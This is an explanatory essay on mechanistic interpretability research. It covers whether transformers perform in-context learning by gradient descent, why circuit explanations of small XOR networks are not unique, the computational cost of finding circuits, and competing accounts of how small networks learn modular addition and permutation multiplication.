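w_new = w − (η/N) Σ (w · x_i − y_i) x_i

If the starting weights are zero, w_new is (η/N) Σ y_i x_i, and the prediction for q is

(η/N) Σ y_i (x_i · q)

An attention head can compute the same expression. It derives a key and a value from each example, and a query from the current position. It scores each example by multiplying the query by the key, then adds up the values, weighted by these scores. Linear attention omits softmax, the function standard attention uses to turn the scores into positive shares that sum to 1. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives weights for one linear attention layer that make its output equal to one gradient step. When gradient descent starts from zero weights, the construction amounts to using x_i as the key, y_i as the value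 and q as the query, and multiplying the total by η/N.

Suppose the examples are x₁ = (1, 0) with y₁ = 2 and x₂ = (0, 1) with y₂ = 4, the query is q = (1, 1), and η = 1. One gradient step gives the weights ½ × [2 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1)] = (1, 2), so the prediction is 1 + 2 = 3. The attention layer gives both examples a score of 1 and computes ½ × (2 × 1 + 4 × 1) = 3. The weights (2, 4) fit both examples exactly and give the correct answer, 6, so the prediction after one step is half the correct value.

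The attention layer multiplies each known answer by the similarity between its example and the query, then adds the results, without ever computing the weights (1, 2). One could equally call this kernel smoothing, a statistical method that predicts from the answers to similar examples, as von Oswald and colleagues point out. Gradient descent and kernel smoothing are both true descriptions of the layer because they describe the same arithmetic.

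Similar constructions exist for other algorithms. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) constructs transformer weights that implement gradient descent, and others that implement ridge regression, which solves for the best coefficients directly while penalising large ones. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) does the same for Newton's method, a much faster procedure. Because a transformer can run any of these algorithms, knowing that it can run gradient descent gives little reason to think that it does.

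### Small transformers trained on regression

To find out what training produces, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, each with ten examples of ten numbers. They compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent at the best learning rate. Across 10,000 test problems, the two made nearly identical predictions, which changed in nearly the same way when the query changed.

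Because two different algorithms could agree this closely, the researchers also looked at the weights. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights left the error unchanged. On inputs larger than any in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse together. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains why training arrives at these weights by proving that a layer of this kind can do no better on such problems. The mechanistic claim about this tiny network therefore rests on much more than matching outputs.

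The evidence is weaker for larger networks. Deeper linear networks generally outperform plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant they named GD++, which also shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most. Matching a five-layer network required tuning ten additional numbers, and the simple rescaling no longer aligned the weights. Networks with standard softmax attention matched the construction less closely. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain "a limited part of a complex process".

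Akyürek and colleagues trained ordinary transformers, with softmax and MLPs, on problems with eight input numbers. The algorithm that fitted best depended on depth:

| Layers | Closest algorithm |
|---|---|
| 1 | One step of gradient descent, though not a close match |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

Least squares picks the weights with the smallest total squared error, and the 16-layer model's predictions matched it very closely. This held even with fewer than eight examples, when many sets of weights fit perfectly and least squares picks the set with the smallest weights overall. But several algorithms reach the least-squares solution, including gradient descent (after enough steps from zero), Newton's method and the direct formula, so the final predictions can't distinguish them.

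Akyürek and colleagues therefore looked for intermediate results. Probes recovered the sum Σ y_i x_i from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. The probes did worse on a control model whose task required no learning from the examples. These results suggest a plausible order of computation, but finding the sum doesn't distinguish gradient descent from ridge regression, because both use it. To test whether the model uses what the probes found, a researcher could replace the state at layer 12 with one from a prompt whose examples imply the weights (5, 0), and check whether the prediction for (1, 1) becomes 5.

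### A faster algorithm that fits better

Predictions from the middle of a network can distinguish algorithms that reach the same final answer. Newton's method improves its estimate much faster than gradient descent because it also uses the curvature of the error. On the two examples above, starting both methods from a prediction of 3 gives:

| Estimate | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
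| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 5.977 |

Gradient descent and Newton's method give the same first two estimates, and both end at 6. But gradient descent takes eight estimates to reach Newton's fourth estimate, and sixteen to reach its fifth.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this difference in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 input numbers and fitted a new output function to each layer to get its prediction. They then found how many steps of each algorithm best matched that prediction. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer added about three Newton steps. The number of gradient steps needed to match the layers grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

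Fu and colleagues then made the inputs vary 100 times as much in some directions as in others. Gradient descent now needed 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton steps. Twelve layers can't plausibly contain 2,000 plain gradient steps, so this is strong evidence against plain gradient descent in these networks. It is weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular, because the steps of BFGS, another fast method, matched the transformer's layers in a similar way. Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some method that uses curvature.

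Defenders of the gradient descent explanation can reply that gradient descent has fast variants. Vladymyrov and colleagues later found one that imitates Newton's method and converges as quickly, according to Fu and colleagues, who instead count this as support for their own view. Part of the disagreement is now about which algorithms should be called gradient descent. If the term covers any procedure that improves an estimate step by step and may correct for curvature, both sides can be right about regression, but the claim that models use gradient descent then rules out much less.

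### The claim about language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the idea to language models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, trained on ordinary text. They dropped softmax from the attention formula and showed that the examples' contribution then has the same form as a change to a weight matrix. They therefore described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, meaning further training of the model itself. In the account by von Oswald and colleagues, the gradient steps instead improve a small regression model, not the transformer.

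Dai and colleagues tested the idea on six text classification tasks. They gave each model up to 32 examples in the prompt and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples, with one training step per example. Of the questions that fine-tuning corrected, in-context learning also got 86% right in the smaller model and 89% in the larger. Even unrelated methods would overlap considerably, because in-context learning got about 76% of *all* questions right on average and both methods would get many of the easier ones right.

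For each layer, they also compared how the prompt examples and fine-tuning changed the attention output. The similarity between the directions of the two changes, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, averaged 0.19 and 0.23 for the two models, against roughly 0 for random changes. Finally, they added momentum, a common refinement of gradient descent, to attention. Models trained with it averaged 54.7% on six tasks, compared with 51.9% without it, which they took as further support. But the modification also makes attention favour recent words, which is known to help language models, so the improvement is weak evidence of a link to gradient descent.

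#### The untrained-network control

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found problems with both the similarity score and the random baseline. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each activation to the same length before measuring how it changed. Deutch and colleagues showed that after this rescaling, two large, unrelated random changes can score 0.25, higher than either model's average. Without the rescaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

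They then applied the same analysis to a network with random weights. Such a network can't learn from examples in its prompt, so any similarity it shows can't come from a learned form of gradient descent. They also corrected the similarity measure for attention scores so that it compares only the changes in those scores.

| Task | Attention output, trained | Attention output, untrained | Attention scores, trained | Attention scores, untrained |
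|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the untrained network's similarity score was as high as the trained one's or higher on four of the five tasks. Since the untrained network does no in-context learning, this similarity is almost no evidence about how in-context learning works. The attention scores are weaker evidence against Dai and colleagues' claim, since the trained network scored clearly higher on SST5 and Subj. Random vectors were too weak a baseline because they share nothing with the model, whereas an untrained network has the same architecture and processes the same examples. Researchers have since used similar controls for state swaps and for the features found by sparse autoencoders.

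Deutch and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning adjusts early layers using information from later ones, while a model reading a prompt passes information only forwards. They tried a version of gradient descent that updates each layer using only the information available at that layer. It raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17 and of attention scores from 0.27 to 0.34. These similarities are still low, but a weaker correspondence remains possible.

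#### Order and output

Shen and colleagues compared the behaviour of in-context learning and gradient descent. The order of examples affects in-context learning, but it makes no difference to standard gradient descent, which averages over all of them. Using Meta's LLaMA-7B, they put eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. The model's output probabilities varied much more between orders under in-context learning than after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning used the examples in sequence.

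Deutch and colleagues reply that sequential gradient descent, which Dai and colleagues used, does depend on the order of the examples. Shen and colleagues did test sequential methods, but over up to 200 passes through the examples, and found that sensitivity to order fell as training went on. Dai and colleagues made only one pass, so this result is weaker evidence against them than it first appears.

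The comparison of outputs is harder to dispute. Switching from in-context learning to fine-tuning changed the model's ten most probable next tokens more than reordering the in-context examples did. Fine-tuning also needed far more data, reaching 42% accuracy on the news task with eight examples and 69% with 512. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may use the examples partly to identify a task it has already learned.

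They also tried fine-tuning only part of a single layer, in case gradient descent acts on a small model inside the larger one, and found similar gaps. But they couldn't test every part, and Akyürek and colleagues place the small model in the activations, where fine-tuning the weights wouldn't reproduce it. These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model, but much weaker evidence against a hidden regression step inside it.

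### An equivalence that holds for any weights

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made the theory more general but has not settled what ordinary language models do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats gradient descent as one of several algorithms that a transformer might learn, depending on its training data. For example, if the inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others, a transformer can learn to rescale its steps to match. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) studies a two-layer linear transformer that uses the same weights in both layers, on problems with two input numbers. With up to 14 examples, the best weights only rescale the gradient, but with 15 or more they also rotate it.

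*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that when an attention layer, including one with softmax attention, feeds an MLP, one can delete the examples from the prompt and get exactly the same output by changing the MLP's first weight matrix. Suppose the attention output is a single number, 5 with the examples and 3 without them, and the MLP multiplies it by 2. The result with the examples is 10. Without them, raising the weight by 4/3, to 10/3, also gives 10. Adding examples one at a time has the same effect as a series of such weight changes, which one can write as steps of gradient descent.

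The proof holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, so it can't show that a model has learned to use gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues describe the weight change as part of a computation that is "never performed on the hardware", and note that any series of additive changes can be written as gradient steps on a suitably chosen error.

Dherin and colleagues offer separate evidence that the changes resemble real learning. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning and reduced the error in a similar way. This model was again specially trained, and the untrained-network control would show how much of the resemblance comes from training. Fine-tuning also produces one set of weights for every later query, whereas the change they derive depends on the query. In general,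 therefore, no single change to the weights can exactly replace the examples.

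## A tiny network with thousands of valid explanations

The researchers who debated gradient descent compared only the algorithms they had thought of. If a network is small enough, a researcher can instead list every candidate explanation and count how many pass the usual tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) did this with networks that compute simple logical functions.

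Their main example is a network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are only four possible input combinations, so the researchers could observe everything the network does in ordinary use. The network has two hidden layers, meaning layers between the input and the output, with three units in each. It has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to choose which to keep and which to delete, few enough for a computer to check them all.

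Méloux and colleagues asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation meets the chosen criteria. The term comes from statistics. If a statistician can see only the sum of two numbers, and it is always 10, more observations won't reveal what the two numbers are, so they are not identifiable.

### Circuit first or algorithm first

One way to search is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits with a circuit error of zero, where the error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning each unit a logic gate and a rule for translating its activation into 0 or 1. Such a mapping is consistent if the translated activations match the gates' outputs on every input.

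Logic gates can compute XOR in more than one way. One circuit computes whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether at least one is 0 (NAND), and outputs 1 if both are true (AND). Another computes whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true (OR). Both circuits can fit the same activations. In the invented network below, two units take the values shown, and the network outputs the smaller value.

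| Inputs | Unit A | Unit B | Output | OR, NAND | Only first, only second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If any activation above 0 counts as a 1, unit A computes OR and unit B computes NAND. If only an activation of 2 counts as a 1, unit A computes whether only the first input is 1, and unit B computes whether only the second is. Both mappings are consistent on all four inputs, so running the network normally can't distinguish between them.

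A state swap can distinguish the two recipes. Suppose a researcher runs the network on (0, 1) but gives unit A the value 0, which it has on (0, 0). OR is now false, so the first recipe predicts an output of 0. The second recipe predicts 1, because unit B still has the value that means "only the second input is 1". The network outputs the smaller of 0 and 2, which is 0, so the second recipe is wrong about how the network uses these units.

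In the real XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with zero error. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

The other way to search is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. The researcher chooses which units might stand for each of the algorithm's variables and scores each choice by interchange intervention accuracy, which is measured by swapping states. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, which score 100% and contain no unnecessary units. Both algorithms reached a perfect score, and a single algorithm could do so in several places. With four possible inputs, there are only 16 pairs of base and source for swapping any one variable, so even this test is limited.

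Méloux and colleagues found many more explanations in larger networks. As the networks grew, the two median counts they report rose from 38 to 910,000 and from 8 to 3,700. The counts fell when a network learned several tasks together, up to four, probably because it had fewer units available for each. In a network trained to recognise digits, they searched only the final layers and still found 3,209 valid circuits.

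### Are the explanations incompatible?

These totals depend on what counts as a different explanation. If a high activation is read as 0 instead of 1, a unit described as computing OR would instead be described as computing NOR, even though the network is the same. If each of six hidden units can be labelled either way, one interpretation could appear in 64 versions. Some of the 535.8 interpretations per circuit may differ only in this way, and there is no agreed rule for removing such duplicates. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and studies how to tell whether two models share an interpretation without first writing it down.

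Having more than one explanation can be harmless, as it is in classical mechanics. Newton's formulation calculates an object's path from the forces on it, while Hamilton's uses its energy. Where both apply, they predict the same path in every experiment, and a physicist can translate one into the other. Few people would say that this leaves a planet's motion unexplained. A defender of mechanistic claims can argue that the XOR network's many explanations are just as harmless. That is right for relabelled gates, but not for the two recipes in the table, because they predict different outputs after a swap.

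A network can also contain more than one circuit for XOR, so the 85 circuits need not contradict each other. The network may use each of them to compute XOR. But researchers usually present a circuit as *the* mechanism for a behaviour, which implies that the network uses no other, and at most one of 85 such claims could be true.

The problem resembles what philosophers of science call underdetermination. *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes one variety, in which the evidence that confirms a theory confirms some rival theory equally well. Some philosophers doubt that this is a general problem. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, calls the thesis that all evidence underdetermines any theory "little more than speculation". In the XOR experiment, however, the rivals are known to exist because the computer lists them. The traditional worry concerns what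 Stanford (2023), in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, calls the "otherwise inaccessible workings of nature", but researchers can access every part of a neural network. They can often design another intervention to separate two rival explanations.

### Choosing the simplest explanation

Researchers can't always choose between circuits by preferring the simplest one that fits, as scientists often do with theories. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, gives a small example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher sets B to 0, the network still gives the right output, so A alone is a faithful circuit. B alone is also faithful, and so are the two together.

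Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between the circuit that contains only A and the one that contains only B. A and B play identical roles in the network, so no preference that treats them alike can break the tie. Both small circuits also make wrong predictions about the network. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead refutes the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the largest circuit passes both tests, and a preference for simplicity would have rejected it.

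Preferring simpler circuits can still rule out those with idle parts. But according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many incompatible circuits remained in the original experiment after the researchers selected for both faithfulness and minimality. Using more varied interventions helps more, since adding a test can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. The interventions to add were obvious in the example with A and B, but in a large network, where one pathway may take over from another only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which ones would distinguish the candidate explanations.

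*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in a series that revisits the XOR experiment, reports a similar pattern. Swapping states between inputs separated the candidate circuits better than simpler interventions or output comparisons did, but left some ambiguity about which connections belonged to the circuit. Even in swap tests, an algorithm that the network doesn't use can score highly if the alignment map is sufficiently flexible.

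### From toy networks to language models

An XOR network has an easy task and spare capacity, so its many explanations may be weak evidence about language models. According to the contravariance principle, harder tasks leave fewer solutions, which fits the drop in the counts when networks learned several tasks. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, another study of small networks trained on logical functions, also found more redundant circuits when the task was simpler. But it found many more equivalent circuits when the hidden layers were wider, and training methods that make a network sparser were only weakly linked to uniqueness. Language models have much harder tasks than XOR but are also vastly larger, so we can't tell from these experiments which effect is stronger in them.

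*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) provides direct evidence from language models. On many standard tasks, it found circuits that performed well but overlapped very little. It measures overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either, so two 100-connection circuits that share 10 would have an overlap of 10/190, or about 5%. It also found a structure of only three connections, none of which was indispensable on its own.

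*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied groups of neurons in three small language models. The models answered questions that require an unstated intermediate answer, such as a question about *The Lion King* that requires identifying Simba to reach the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have on a simpler question that asks only for the intermediate answer. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the final one. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect.

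Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The full group was rarely necessary. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident and in 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. However, Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

These subsets may all belong to one mechanism. Yavuz found that the neurons' combined effect was close to the sum of their separate effects, at least after scaling. Suppose that the correct answer leads by 3.5 logits and each of the 12 neurons can reduce that lead by 1. Any four of them would then change the answer, so the group contains three separate sets that each suffice, but the only mechanism is a sum of 12 small contributions. Changing a more confident answer would take more neurons, so the group could contain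 fewer separate sets. Results like these refute the claim that four particular neurons are the mechanism, but they don't show that the model has several mechanisms.

### The cost of searching

Yavuz could test every subset because each group had only 12 neurons. A group of 300 has more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe, so researchers have to search selectively. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many such searches are also intractable for MLPs.

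They show, for example, that finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on a single input is NP-complete. No known method for such problems stays fast in every case as the network grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow, or if the circuit can be slightly larger than the smallest one. If the circuit has to work on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that is believed to be harder still. Counting the valid circuits is also intractable, so the number that Méloux and colleagues calculated may be infeasible to calculate for a large network.

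It is easier to find a circuit that reproduces the output and identify one neuron in it whose removal would change the output. A researcher can start with the whole network and delete neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the last deletion is a solution, and finding it in a network of a thousand neurons takes at most a thousand tests. But the circuit may contain any number of useless neurons, and deleting neurons in a different order may lead to a different circuit. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular automated method, which removes components one by one if the effect on behaviour is small, is well suited to this easier problem and unlikely to solve the harder ones. This would help explain why circuits found in language models can change with small changes in method.

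The proofs concern the worst case. Trained networks might have some structure that makes good circuits easy to find, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. The difficulty of finding a circuit is also a separate problem from non-identifiability. A network could have exactly one smallest circuit that would take impossibly long to find, whereas a computer can quickly find a great many circuits in the XOR network. Someone who reports a circuit in a language model may face both problems, and usually can't say how many other circuits would have passed the same tests.

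### Does uniqueness matter?

Méloux and colleagues say researchers can respond to this result by adopting stricter criteria, or by no longer expecting a unique explanation and asking only that an explanation help them predict and control the network. They think uniqueness matters more when the aim is understanding. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) goes further and rejects the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. It proposes judging a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

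This standard is reasonable, but more demanding than it may appear. Explanations that agree on all four XOR inputs predict the unmodified network's output equally well, but they can disagree about what the network will do after someone changes it. Anyone who wants to make such a change needs to know the result. In the network with units A and B, an engineer who believed that A was the whole mechanism would wrongly expect the output to be 0 for every input after she set A to 0.

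*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also argues that researchers can choose their explanatory goals freely without making the answer arbitrary. Once they decide which questions an explanation must answer, which forms it may take and how to measure its errors, the network determines how well each candidate does. If several candidates do equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For the XOR network, that would mean reporting 85 circuits instead of only the first one the search found.

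## Rival accounts of the same arithmetic networks

In the XOR experiment, a computer listed the rival explanations of one network. Researchers working by hand have also reached different explanations of the same networks, even for tasks that mathematicians understand completely. The best-studied cases are small networks that learn modular addition or the multiplication of permutations. These networks get nearly every answer right, and researchers can test them on every possible input, so the disagreement is only about the mechanism.

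### Addition as rotation

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Modulo 12, 9 + 5 is 2, because the numbers start again after a full turn. One way to compute this is to add angles. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Together they make 420°, a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, argued that a one-layer transformer learns this method. They trained it to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs, and only much later in training began to answer the others correctly, a delay that researchers call grokking. On their account, the trained network turns each number a into the cosine and sine of an angle wa and combines them with a rule from trigonometry:

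cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

A similar rule gives the sine. Each possible answer c then gets a logit proportional to cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct.

On one circle of 113 points, the right answer would score 1, only slightly more than its neighbours' 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles, each with its own frequency w, which sets how far round the circle a step of 1 goes. Suppose a network adding modulo 12 uses one circle with steps of 30° and another with steps of 150°. For 9 + 5, the answer 2 scores 1 + 1 = 2. The answer 3 is off by 30° on one circle and 150° on the other, so it scores 0.87 − 0.87 = 0.

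Nanda and colleagues found five frequencies throughout the trained network. Of its 512 MLP units, 433 each closely followed waves of a single frequency. A formula with five adjustable numbers, one per frequency, explained 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million logits. Removing any of the five from the logits greatly increased the loss. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing all the others at once reduced the loss by 70%.

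There would be no reason for a memorised table of answers to depend on five frequencies, so this dependence is very strong evidence against one. The frequencies whose removal does no harm serve as a control. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) makes this control explicit by also keeping or removing frequencies chosen at random. But removing a frequency mainly tests whether the network uses waves, and reveals much less about how it combines them.

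### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a second way that networks combine the two numbers. They call the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". Both represent the numbers as points on circles, but the clock multiplies the points' coordinates, while the pizza takes their midpoint.

On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 9 and 5 and the midpoint of 8 and 6 both lie between the centre and 7. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is 1 itself, directly opposite 7. All three pairs add up to 2 on the dial, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 1 to 7. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, so a network can find the sum by identifying which line the midpoint is on. This requires only absolute values, which an MLP can compute easily.

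The pizza's weakness is pairs of opposite numbers. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although the sums are 2 and 0. The formulas for the logits show the same weakness:

clock: cos w(a + b − c)

pizza: |cos w(a − b)/2| × cos w(a + b − c)

The clock algorithm gives the correct answer a score of 1 for every pair of numbers. On a circle with 30° steps, the pizza algorithm gives the correct answer 0.87 for 8 + 6, 0.5 for 9 + 5 and 0 for 10 + 4. The two algorithms can therefore give the same answers with different degrees of confidence. A network that uses the pizza algorithm needs several circles, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

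Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that add modulo 59. Network A had constant attention, which gives both numbers the same weight, and network B had ordinary attention.

| Measurement | Clock predicts | Pizza predicts | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of nudging either number's embedding | Low | Near 100% | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Variation in the correct logit among pairs the same distance apart, relative to all pairs | High | Low | 0.17 | 0.85 |

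Network A's constant attention partly builds in its symmetry, so the logits are better evidence that it uses the pizza algorithm. When the researchers kept only one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in network A's logits and the clock formula about 75%. Someone who knew only the clock algorithm could easily have taken 75% as support for it. With one circle, network A's accuracy also fell to zero for pairs at particular distances, as expected from the pizza algorithm, while network B's accuracy did not depend on distance.

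Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually from constant to ordinary and found a sharp transition from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. But only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and about 6 to 12% of deeper ones, had embeddings that met their strict test for a circle. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left for later work the question of how those networks add.

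Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are separate algorithms in trained networks. They grouped neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole, including in models that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both the supposed clocks and pizzas, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the input to each group. Plotted in those dimensions, the inputs filled a disc, as midpoints do, whereas the clock predicts a circle. They also proved that the clock cannot arise if each neuron adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* and the waves meet certain symmetry conditions. Trained networks overwhelmingly satisfied these conditions.

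This seriously challenges the multiplication step in the original account, although the evidence for a few key frequencies still holds. Networks A and B also still differ on the measurements in the table, so part of the disagreement is about how much two networks can differ and still count as using the same algorithm.

### Group multiplication by matrices or cosets

A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the six ways of shuffling three cards. Multiplying two shuffles means finding the single shuffle with the same effect as doing one and then the other. Two teams trained networks of the same design to multiply pairs of the 120 shuffles of five cards, and reached different conclusions about how the networks do it.

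In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed an algorithm based on representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the shuffles. If three cards sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every shuffle is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2×2 matrix can describe. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for shuffles a and b, multiplies them, and then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each possible answer c. The logit for c is the trace of the final matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. For the correct answer, the final matrix leaves the triangle unchanged and has a trace of 2. For a wrong answer, it is either a reflection, with a trace of 0, or a rotation by 120° or 240°, with a trace of −1. The rotation method for modular addition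 is a special case in which all the matrices are rotations.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that the network instead sorts shuffles into sets called cosets. The shuffles that leave the first card in place form a subgroup, a smaller group within the group. Combining each member of a subgroup with the same shuffle gives a coset. With three cards, the cosets of this subgroup can sort the six shuffles into three pairs by where they put the first card.

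Shuffle b followed by shuffle a moves the first card to position 3 if b puts that card in the position that a moves to position 3. To test this, the network can assign −1, 0 or 1 to b according to whether it puts the card in position 1, 2 or 3, assign a the opposite number for the position it moves to position 3, and add the two numbers. The sum is 0 exactly when the positions match. Otherwise, either the neuron that computes this sum or a partner with the signs reversed becomes active and lowers the logits of all shuffles that move the first card to position 3. Nine such tests, one for each combination of card and position, are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

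Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits the coset account equally well:

| Finding | Matrix account | Coset account |
|---|---|---|
| Logits resemble traces | Predicts it | Predicts it |
| Embeddings use only a few representations | Predicts it | Mostly predicts it |
| The neurons contain the matrix for the product ab | Predicts it | Does not predict it |
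| Removing the parts that the account identifies does great harm | Predicts it | Predicts it |
| Neurons are almost constant within cosets | Does not predict it | Predicts it |

Chughtai and colleagues found that the traces of two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The three-card example shows why this result can't show which account is right. The correct answer and another shuffle agree about where to put all three cards, one card or none. The corresponding traces are 2, 0 and −1, each one less than the number of agreements. A network that counts agreements therefore produces the same pattern of logits as one that multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues prove that counting shared cosets also produces logits that correlate with traces in the networks they studied.

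The embeddings used only 17 of the 120 independent dimensions available. Sixteen correspond to the entries of a 4×4 matrix, and one records whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the embeddings are a lookup table of matrices. Stander and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to cosets, because numbers that are constant within suitable cosets also involve only a few representations.

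The strongest evidence for matrix multiplication seems to be that Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrix for ab from the neurons almost perfectly. Removing this information raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. But any network that identifies ab correctly must contain enough information to work out the matrix for ab, and removing that information would ruin the network's performance whatever mechanism it used. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the simple case of even and odd shuffles.

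Their own ablations have a similar limitation. In 126 of 128 networks, removing the neurons that did not follow cosets left accuracy unchanged. This shows that the remaining neurons suffice, but they can also fit the matrix account. The concentration on cosets is better evidence, because the matrix account gives no reason to expect it. More than 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, and for the vast majority of these, the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total.

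Stander and colleagues also tested their account by intervention. They replaced the network's ReLU function, which changes negative numbers to 0, with a function that makes them positive. The loss fell to about a five-millionth of its previous value, and they thought only the coset account could explain this. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated this and the other interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups that could provide useful cosets. Every intervention changed performance in the same direction as in the original experiments. The interventions are therefore weak evidence for cosets, because they have similar effects where there are no useful cosets to find.

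### An account that includes both

Wu and colleagues then found a structure that explains both teams' observations. In the three-card example, the matrices that rotate and reflect the triangle also swap its corners. A neuron can store how far a particular corner lies along a fixed direction after a shuffle. This number comes from the entries of a matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It also depends only on where the shuffle sends that corner, so it is the same for every shuffle in a coset. For five cards, the simplest version replaces the triangle's corners with five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and the network needs neurons for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points.

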